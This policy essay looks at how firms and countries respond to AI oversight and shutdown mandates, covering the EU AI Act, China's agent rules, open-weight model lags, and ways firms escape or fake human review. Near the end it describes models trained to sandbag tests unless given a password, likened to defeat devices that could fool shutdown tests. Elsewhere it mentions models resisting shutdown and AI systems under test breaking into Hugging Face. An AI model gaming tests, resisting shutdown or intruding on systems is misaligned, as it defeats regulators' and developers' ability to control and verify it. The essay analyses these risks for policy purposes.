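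Nobody has yet observed AI companies shopping around among EU countries' regulatory sandboxes. Spain opened the first sandbox under the EU AI Act in April 2025 and chose 12 of 44 applicants, including one with a tool that checks job applications. The number of applicants shows some demand, but they had no rival scheme to choose from. EU countries now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, and the AI Office will run an EU-wide one, which could give small firms less reason to shop around.

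### Did competitive pressure postpone the oversight duties?

Because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties, none of the conduct described so far directly tests Article 14. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from the Act, notes that the evidence companies would have produced by complying does not yet exist in mature form.

The postponement may itself be an effect of competition. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, arguing that unclear rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. These companies are well established in Europe and did not need to move to get a later deadline.

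The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it would have had to guess whether its stop control or its reviewers were good enough. This explanation is credible because Ahern had already warned in 2025 that work on the standards would continue into 2026. eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the United Nations, similarly sees the delay as a sign that the EU's ambitions exceeded its capacity to regulate.

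But late standards did not make a 16-month delay inevitable. The Act let the Commission fill the gap with its own specifications, though Ahern thought time was short for that too. The amending law also eased some paperwork for mid-sized companies, which late standards can't explain. However, legislators kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove, and they added new bans. The late standards probably explain most of the delay, while competitive pressure helps explain why the Commission paired it with lighter duties.

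Pressure on legislators is easier to see in California, where a missing standard could not be blamed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that after SB 1047 was vetoed, Wiener's replacement bill lost safety and liability provisions under industry lobbying. Trading firms had defeated Regulation AT in much the same way. In California, however, the pressure later reversed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the narrower law a mistake after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had by then asked for a broader law.

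Under the new EU dates, oversight duties will apply to hiring software from December 2027 but to AI in medical devices only eight months later, which will give researchers a better test because they can compare how the two change. Companies may complicate the comparison by launching early because, according to Cooley, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A rush of launches in the autumn of 2027 would be a sign of arbitrage, though a company that regularly makes major changes to its software would soon lose the exemption.

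## Would one country's mandate hand the market to foreign rivals?

A mandate can hurt domestic firms even if none of them moves abroad, because their customers can buy from foreign rivals instead. European executives were worried about competitiveness when they asked for a pause in the AI Act. American companies and officials make a similar argument about China, and usually add that falling behind would endanger national security as well as profits.

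### The argument against going first

The strongest form of the argument has three steps. Oversight delays AI products or makes them more expensive. Chinese companies do not bear the same burden. And a country that loses its lead in AI may never regain it, because the new leader can use its income, customers and best systems to pull further ahead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes many versions of the argument that regulation at home would help foreign rivals. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained that President Biden's executive order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations". Sam Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

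OpenAI made the argument in most detail in a letter to the White House's science office on 13 March 2025. Its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote that America's lead over China was "not wide" and shrinking, and that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". Lehane used the term unusually, to mean that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so an American company would pay to comply while a Chinese rival ignored the law. This competitive disadvantage comes from uneven enforcement and doesn't require any company to relocate.

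Abiri misreads the letter as a warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight. Abiri also says OpenAI objected to "even modest" requirements, but Lehane wrote about burdensome ones. OpenAI did make the relocation argument three weeks later, but in a copyright submission to the British government.

Lehane's point about enforcement is reasonable, but stronger for a state than for a country or the EU. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. But anyone in Italy could still download the model itself and run it without the company.

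OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the argument. Lehane wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership to be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models, and gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. He listed three other Chinese advantages: the state's power to marshal resources, its infrastructure deals abroad, and its companies' freedom to ignore copyright. When OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same office that October, it linked the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy. So even by OpenAI's account, oversight rules are one of several influences on competition with China. By August 2026 the company was asking California to make SB 53 stricter.

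The size of the danger also depends on the market. An enforceable sales-based rule puts American companies at a disadvantage only abroad, and only if their government makes them keep the same controls for foreign customers.

### Can a few months' lead decide the race?

Abiri replies that giving up regulation makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows development enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer despite the risks of haste.

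The strongest part of the reply is the evidence that a lead would not last. On a popular ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. These large advantages did not preserve the lead, so skipping safety checks probably would not have either.

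Those figures end at a point that favors Abiri's argument. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap between models that anyone can download and those that companies keep private was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. But the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, so Abiri's conclusion holds up better than the trend it relies on.

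A short lead also makes delay more dangerous in one respect, because a developer three months ahead loses its whole lead if a mandate holds it back for three months. That may not matter for long if customers switch whenever a better model appears, but it matters more if they are slow to switch, as a bank might be after building its software around one company's agent. Abiri mentions these switching costs, but the evidence in the reply concerns what models can do, not whether customers stay.

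The evidence that oversight costs little speed is weaker, because most of it compares good regulation with bad regulation:

- A British scheme for testing financial products cut the time needed for approval by 40%, but relative to the regulator's usual process, not to a market without approvals.
- The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave them more money and deadlines. Drug companies would still reach the market sooner with no review at all, though at a terrible cost to patients.
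- IBM reported that better records of where its data came from cut the time needed to clear data for use by more than half. That was a company's own programme, and the result is its own estimate.

Abiri also cites Cohen and Tubb's analysis as confirmation that environmental rules consistently drive innovation, but they studied competitiveness and most often found no significant effect. Abiri concedes that poorly designed rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year. Together, the examples make a good case for clear rules and well-funded regulators, but they do not show that a company with oversight duties can keep up with one that has none.

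A country's safety is partly a separate question from its market share. Abiri argues that racing does not make a country safer, because haste spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and could end with systems that nobody controls. A government might accept some lost sales to avoid those dangers. But one country's restraint does not remove the danger from its rival's systems. In the two-team race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a law that bound only one team would make disaster much less likely, but the team that obeyed would usually lose. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than an accident could reasonably reject such a law.

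### Does China require human oversight of AI agents?

China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026, called the Implementation Opinions. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers and officials should distinguish three tiers of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
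- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

The Opinions state that users should keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions. They don't specify which decisions belong in which tier, so it is unclear whether an agent may send a payment or delete a file without asking. "Final say" could mean that the user must approve each action beforehand, which makes supervision expensive, or that the user can reverse an action afterwards, which costs much less but is of little use once an agent has sent a confidential email.

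Under the Opinions, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and to impose registration, testing and product recalls there. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reporting and industry self-regulation. They also call for tools that can detect and block improper behaviour, but do not require a stop button for each system.

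The same document promotes agents in 19 areas, including factories, power grids, hospitals and courts. It supports a wider government plan for the adoption rate of agents and similar products to exceed 70% by 2027. Officials therefore have to restrain agents while spreading them quickly. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way, and reports that many Chinese experts think spending limits, restricted permissions and shutdown mechanisms will keep agents under control.

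### Are China's agent rules binding?

Commentators disagree about the document's status. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, treats it as part of a shift towards "more detailed, operational and risk-based rules". Xinhua, the state news agency, calls it a set of guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as "high-level opinions".

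By themselves, the Opinions do not bind companies. They contain no start date and no penalties of their own, and most of their provisions direct officials to study, develop or encourage something. The registration and recall measures depend on other laws. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* classifies the Opinions as a policy and notes that China has no dedicated rules for agents yet. Chinese companies may still comply, since they depend on officials' goodwill, but a company that ignored the three tiers would not be breaking a specific law.

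There appears to be no public case of the authorities punishing a company for departing from the Opinions. China began a national AI enforcement campaign in April 2026, but it predated the Opinions and concerned matters such as unregistered services and unlabelled AI content. The clearest follow-up so far is a voluntary self-discipline convention on agents, which 20 organisations including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei issued on 4 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Two days later China News Service reported, in *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), that the industry ministry would tighten its control over which agent devices may connect to networks.

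Other Chinese rules are binding, and some are strict. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months in 2023 during a security assessment. Later products passed faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Since March 2026, some highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety or health have needed an outside ethics review. China's 2021 law on personal information also lets people refuse certain decisions made solely by automated means, much as the GDPR does.

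Binding rules have led Chinese companies to withdraw products too. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the customised agents in Doubao and Qwen in July 2026, just as rules on humanlike AI companions took effect, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The withdrawals show that China is willing to restrict popular products, but they don't show that it insists on human control of agents, because the rules concern emotional dependence and exclude workplace assistants.

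Chinese developers are therefore regulated, but they face no general, binding duty to keep agents under human oversight. Their American and European competitors currently don't either. That will change if Congress or California passes a shutdown law, or in December 2027, when the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin. China could have its own law by then. Legal 500 reports that the government's 2026 plan calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, though no official draft exists.

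### Models that nobody can switch off

A mandate that covered only hosted services would still cover most of what matters if open-weight models, which anyone can run beyond the developer's control, were far behind the best hosted models.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a combined index of ability and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

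Other measures give a longer delay. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Measure | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American model on the same day | 177 days |
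| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. All these figures leave out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the gap between the leading laboratories' best models and those anyone can download is probably wider than they show.

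A customer who wants to avoid a developer's off switch therefore gives up three to ten months of progress. For many jobs, that loss is small. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one.

But few customers would change models just to avoid a shutdown requirement, because a shutdown mechanism has almost no effect on them until someone uses it. The price difference is a much stronger reason to change, and it exists without any mandate. Foreign customers may be an exception. After the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline, a hospital in another country could reasonably prefer a model that no American official can shut down.

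The small gap between hosted and open models is a bigger problem for safety than for sales. If a hosted model develops a dangerous skill in January, an open model with the same skill may appear in April, and nobody can withdraw it. A duty that covers only hosted services would then give the authorities control over each new ability for only about three months, or perhaps ten if the private tests are right. That time is still useful for repairing vulnerable software, for example.

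Legislators could also place a shutdown duty on the cloud companies that businesses use to run the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most businesses would rent the hardware or buy access from a cloud company. The AI Kill Switch Act might already cover a very large cloud company that offered such a model to customers, but it would not cover a business that ran the model only for itself.

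A government could instead forbid companies to publish powerful models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The ban would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but not Moonshot from releasing Kimi, which is the better model. China has little reason to adopt a similar ban, since the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* makes open-source AI a national priority. The foreign-rival argument is most convincing against this kind of ban, because domestic companies would lose the whole market for open models to foreign rivals.

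### Which duty would slow a country down?

A shutdown duty mostly affects when a company can release a model. Suppose that testing the off switch adds two weeks to each release, and that a developer with a 93-day lead releases four models a year. If its engineers can work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes two weeks later, and the lead shrinks once, to 79 days. If each test also delays work on the next model, the company loses 56 days a year and its lead disappears in about 20 months.

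The smaller loss is more likely for hosted models, because different people can do the testing and the shutdown of Anthropic's models suggests that much of the equipment already exists. Training a model not to resist shutdown could take longer, especially if it needs new research, but a company has good reasons to do that work anyway.

A supervision duty affects every use of the model. At the costs assumed for the large lender, an automated decision that a foreign competitor sells for 10 cents would cost 11.2 cents at home with only a stop control, or 63 cents with only a one-minute human review. Even if a reviewer is always free, that review also makes an agent's ten-second job take seven times as long.

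The foreign-rival argument is therefore much stronger against a broad supervision duty than against a shutdown duty. But a supervision duty need not favour foreign AI developers. The AI Act leaves deployers to provide the overseers, so a German bank will pay them the same whether its model comes from France or China. The bank itself may suffer if it competes abroad with banks that don't pay for review.

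A supervision duty can also cover open-weight models. From December 2027, a European employer that ranks job applicants with a downloaded copy of Kimi will need a competent person to oversee it, as it would for a hosted American model. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can't switch that copy off, but a regulator can still fine the employer for failing to oversee it.

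## Can firms avoid oversight duties by redesigning or relabelling the product?

A firm can sometimes escape an oversight duty legally, without moving abroad or giving up customers, by changing its product or how it describes the product so that the rule no longer applies. Uber tried this in San Francisco by arguing that a car with a person behind the wheel was not "autonomous". It failed within a week, partly because the cars were visible on the street. Software is harder to police because a covered product and an exempt one may differ only by a sentence in the manual.

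### Ways around the AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this kind of conduct "avoision". It follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and it saves the firm money. They sort avoision under the AI Act by what the firm hopes to escape: the whole Act, particular provisions, or a heavily regulated category.

A firm can try to escape the whole Act by having staff outside the EU handle its software's output before anything reaches EU clients. Suppose a recruitment company runs its CV-ranking system in Canada, where staff read the rankings and send their own shortlist to a client in Madrid. The company can argue that the client is using the staff's judgement and not the output of an AI system. The argument is shaky, because the Act's preamble extends its scope to foreign output intended for use in the EU, but a court would still have to decide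 whether the shortlist is the system's output or the staff's.

Other firms can use the Act's exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could keep a diagnostic system in its laboratory as a research project, use the project to attract scarce engineers, and put off the oversight work until it decides to sell the system. The Act also exempts a lot of open-source AI, but not high-risk systems, so publishing the software would not help the company much.

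A firm can sometimes change a product's regulatory category just by marketing it differently. AI that marks students' work is generally high-risk, while general-purpose models have separate duties that do not include human oversight under Article 14. A company can sell schools a general-purpose model and mention marking as one of its uses. If a school then uses the model to mark essays, the school may take on the provider's duties, although it knows far less about the model than the company does.

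Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, so they relied on older cases. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

### How adding a person can remove a duty

A rule that covers only fully automated decisions gives firms an incentive to add a person who has no effect on the outcome, because that is the cheapest way to avoid it. The AI Act is less vulnerable to this tactic because its definition of an AI system includes software that makes recommendations, and Article 14 specifically mentions systems that advise people who then decide.

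Article 22 of the GDPR is easier to avoid. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. A lender whose clerk approves every refusal the computer suggests can say that its decisions are not "solely" automated.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder for firms to avoid oversight duties by redesigning or relabelling their products in its first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates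 scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

On that view, neither company had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case worried about this gap.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract, as National Law Review reports. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", so it did not matter that bank staff were involved or that the refusal came from the bank.

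The court gave no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60 might not be, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart without the bank's records. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision. They also argue that a firm can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22, so hiring a reviewer to satisfy one law may not satisfy the other.

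### Why silence proved nothing in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when firms judge for themselves how much influence their software has. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law does not require human oversight, but it covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

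- relies on the tool's score alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Suppose an employer gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each. The law applies. If the employer cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and many of the same people may get the job.

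*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, tested compliance a few months after the law took effect. The study had 155 students pose as job seekers and search for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers checked the students' findings, then wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

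They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not have used such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was not covered, or might still have been looking for an auditor. It might also have had an audit but hidden it, put it somewhere hard to find, or sent its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied. The 18 audits would mean high compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but low compliance if 200 did.

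Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This is a lawful way to avoid the duty, and perhaps legislators would welcome it.

Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually begin to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

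Publication of audits remained rare. Metaxa et al. (2025) knew of only 116 by early November 2024. The city department that enforces the law has since become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), but it still has to establish that a tool is covered before it can penalise anyone for not publishing an audit.

*Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting the audits in one place. These changes would make the law much easier to enforce. The broader coverage would also remove an incentive to rely less on the software, because an employer that really gave people more say would still have to pay for the audit.

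### Exemptions, thresholds and unreleased models

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system used in a sensitive area such as education is not high-risk if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that looks for patterns in decisions people have already made and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions "without proper human review".

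For example, a school might use software to flag grades that look inconsistent with a teacher's earlier marking. The software is a useful check if the teacher thinks about each flag, but if she changes every flagged grade, the software is in effect setting those grades. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemption sets no standard for this review and that no authority checks the provider's assessment before the product goes on sale. The Article 14 safeguards against relying too much on a machine apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover exempt software.

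Two limits make this exemption harder to abuse than New York's definition. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work, always counts as high-risk in these areas. That should keep most software for ranking job applicants subject to the rule. Providers that claim the exemption must also document their reasoning and register the system, so regulators will at least have a list of companies to question.

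Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but firms can stop just short of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply from $500 million in revenue. If a switch and its procedures cost $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $25 million in revenue to pay for them. A company at $499 million would do better to stay there than to grow to $510 million. Splitting the business in two would not help, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue together. A company with billions in revenue has no such incentive, so the threshold would mostly help firms already close to it avoid the duty.

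Computing thresholds are easier to get around. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and models in this category carry extra duties on testing and security. Yew and colleagues describe how a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but falls below the threshold. A regulator then has to decide whether the large model's training counts towards the small one's total. Developers can also spread training across many separate devices, which makes the total hard to measure.

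A developer that never releases its large model may escape most of the duties on it. Neither the AI Act nor the House bill fully covers unreleased models, so a company could use one to write its own software for a year and gain a commercial advantage without having to provide a stop control. This gap already matters for safety, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. It can also distort competition, because a rival that sells its best model immediately has to pay for oversight sooner.

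### What a signature costs

A firm can also accept that a rule applies and comply with it only on paper. For the large lender with 10 million applications a year, one-minute reviews cost €5.33 million. If its reviewers click "approve" after three seconds, the cost falls to about €267,000. A competitor that does this saves 51 cents per application and can still show the same evidence of compliance: a named person's approval on every file.

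The careful lender loses business to a rival that appears equally compliant to the regulator, which restores the competitive disadvantage the mandate was supposed to remove. The careful lender may even be worse off than before the law, when it could advertise that a person read every application, because now every lender can say the same.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, warns that oversight rules also let agencies and software vendors push responsibility for errors onto junior staff. A clerk who signs off on a decision can be blamed for a mistake even if they had only three seconds to review the file.

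### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Token oversight is a bigger problem because not everyone who looks at a computer's recommendation can spot a bad one. Green compared 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people behave. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some required that officials be free to overrule the computer, and the strictest called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, and that the rules make governments feel safe in adopting flawed algorithms.

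Later experiments mostly support the first part of that conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
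| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, though they still got over half of those cases wrong. An employer that wants oversight to work therefore has to pay for experience as well as time, which makes real review even more expensive than having someone merely sign off.

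Hiring shows a similar pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. When the system favoured candidates of one race, people favoured them too, up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters and their jobs did not depend on their choices, so trained staff might do better.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with AI did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI. As AI improves, people will be better than it at fewer tasks, and a reviewer who overrules the system may more often make the decision worse.

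But human involvement may have purposes other than accuracy. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) discusses whether regulators should judge it by error rates or by something else. A person who has lost a benefit may want someone to listen to an objection and take responsibility for the answer. A reviewer can do that without being better than the software at predicting who will repay a loan, but needs more than three seconds to do it.

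Green would shift the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use the algorithm. A government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. This would stop many useless reviews before they began. But the process would be slow, and a private company might have to show its plans to competitors.

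### How to test whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues suggest combining their two methods of checking oversight, starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would keep costs down, but a well-prepared firm can avoid the experiment by giving clear answers to every question. A regulator would probably catch more token oversight if it also chose some firms for experiments at random.

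A simple way to test reviewers is to plant errors among the ordinary cases and count how many they catch. If their true catch rate is 80%, a test with 20 planted errors could easily give a result anywhere from about 60% to 95%, while a test with 400 would usually be within four percentage points of the true rate. The larger test can distinguish a good team from a mediocre one, whereas 20 errors are enough to identify a team that isn't checking but little else.

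If one case in 20 contains a planted error, a test with 400 errors requires 8,000 cases. The large lender handles that many in a morning, but the small lender, with 10,000 applications a year, would need almost ten months. Regulators could accept a less precise test for small firms, or let several firms that use the same system pool their results. Pooling would be cheaper but less reliable, because reviewers who do well in one office may be rushed in another. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how often to repeat such tests, since a software update or a change of staff could make the results outdated.

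Planting errors to test overseers works only if everyone agrees on what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that is supposed to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If ten men and ten women apply and the system selects four men and three women, the ratio is 75% and the system fails. Selecting one more woman would bring it to 100%. An overseer who lets the result stand may be inattentive, or may reasonably think that a difference of one person proves nothing.

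Checking records is a cheaper way to test whether human review is real. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine when reviewers made their decisions. Ten thousand approvals at three seconds each would be hard to defend, and the AI Act already requires deployers to keep automatic logs. A firm could respond by making its staff wait a minute before they click, but it would then be paying most of the cost of a real review and have less reason to fake one.

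Vague standards also affect honest firms. Langer and colleagues expect that some small businesses will avoid AI because they cannot tell what would satisfy a regulator, while firms can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. This vagueness gives firms with good lawyers an advantage over those with good reviewers.

### Is a shutdown duty easier to test?

An inspector can mostly test compliance with a shutdown duty by pressing the button, timing how long the system takes to stop and checking whether it restarts. The result does not depend on anyone's attention or on a disputed idea of fairness, so a shutdown duty is more likely than a supervision duty to bind all competitors equally.

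A shutdown test is less conclusive for an AI system that might behave differently during testing. Yew and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained language models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password, and compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. A developer could in principle use the same trick to pass a shutdown test, and a model might learn something similar without anyone intending it. Inspectors can reduce the risk by cutting power or network access from outside the model, so that the test does not depend on how the model behaves.

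A working shutdown switch is also useless if staff don't use it. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their faulty program but had no procedure for doing so. An unannounced drill would test the staff as well as the switch. But a company that earns $10 billion a year from its model would lose about $570,000 in revenue from half an hour offline, and its customers would lose the service. So regulators would probably hold such drills rarely, or shut down only a small share of the traffic. A partial shutdown would show whether staff can act quickly, but not whether they would dare to stop everything.
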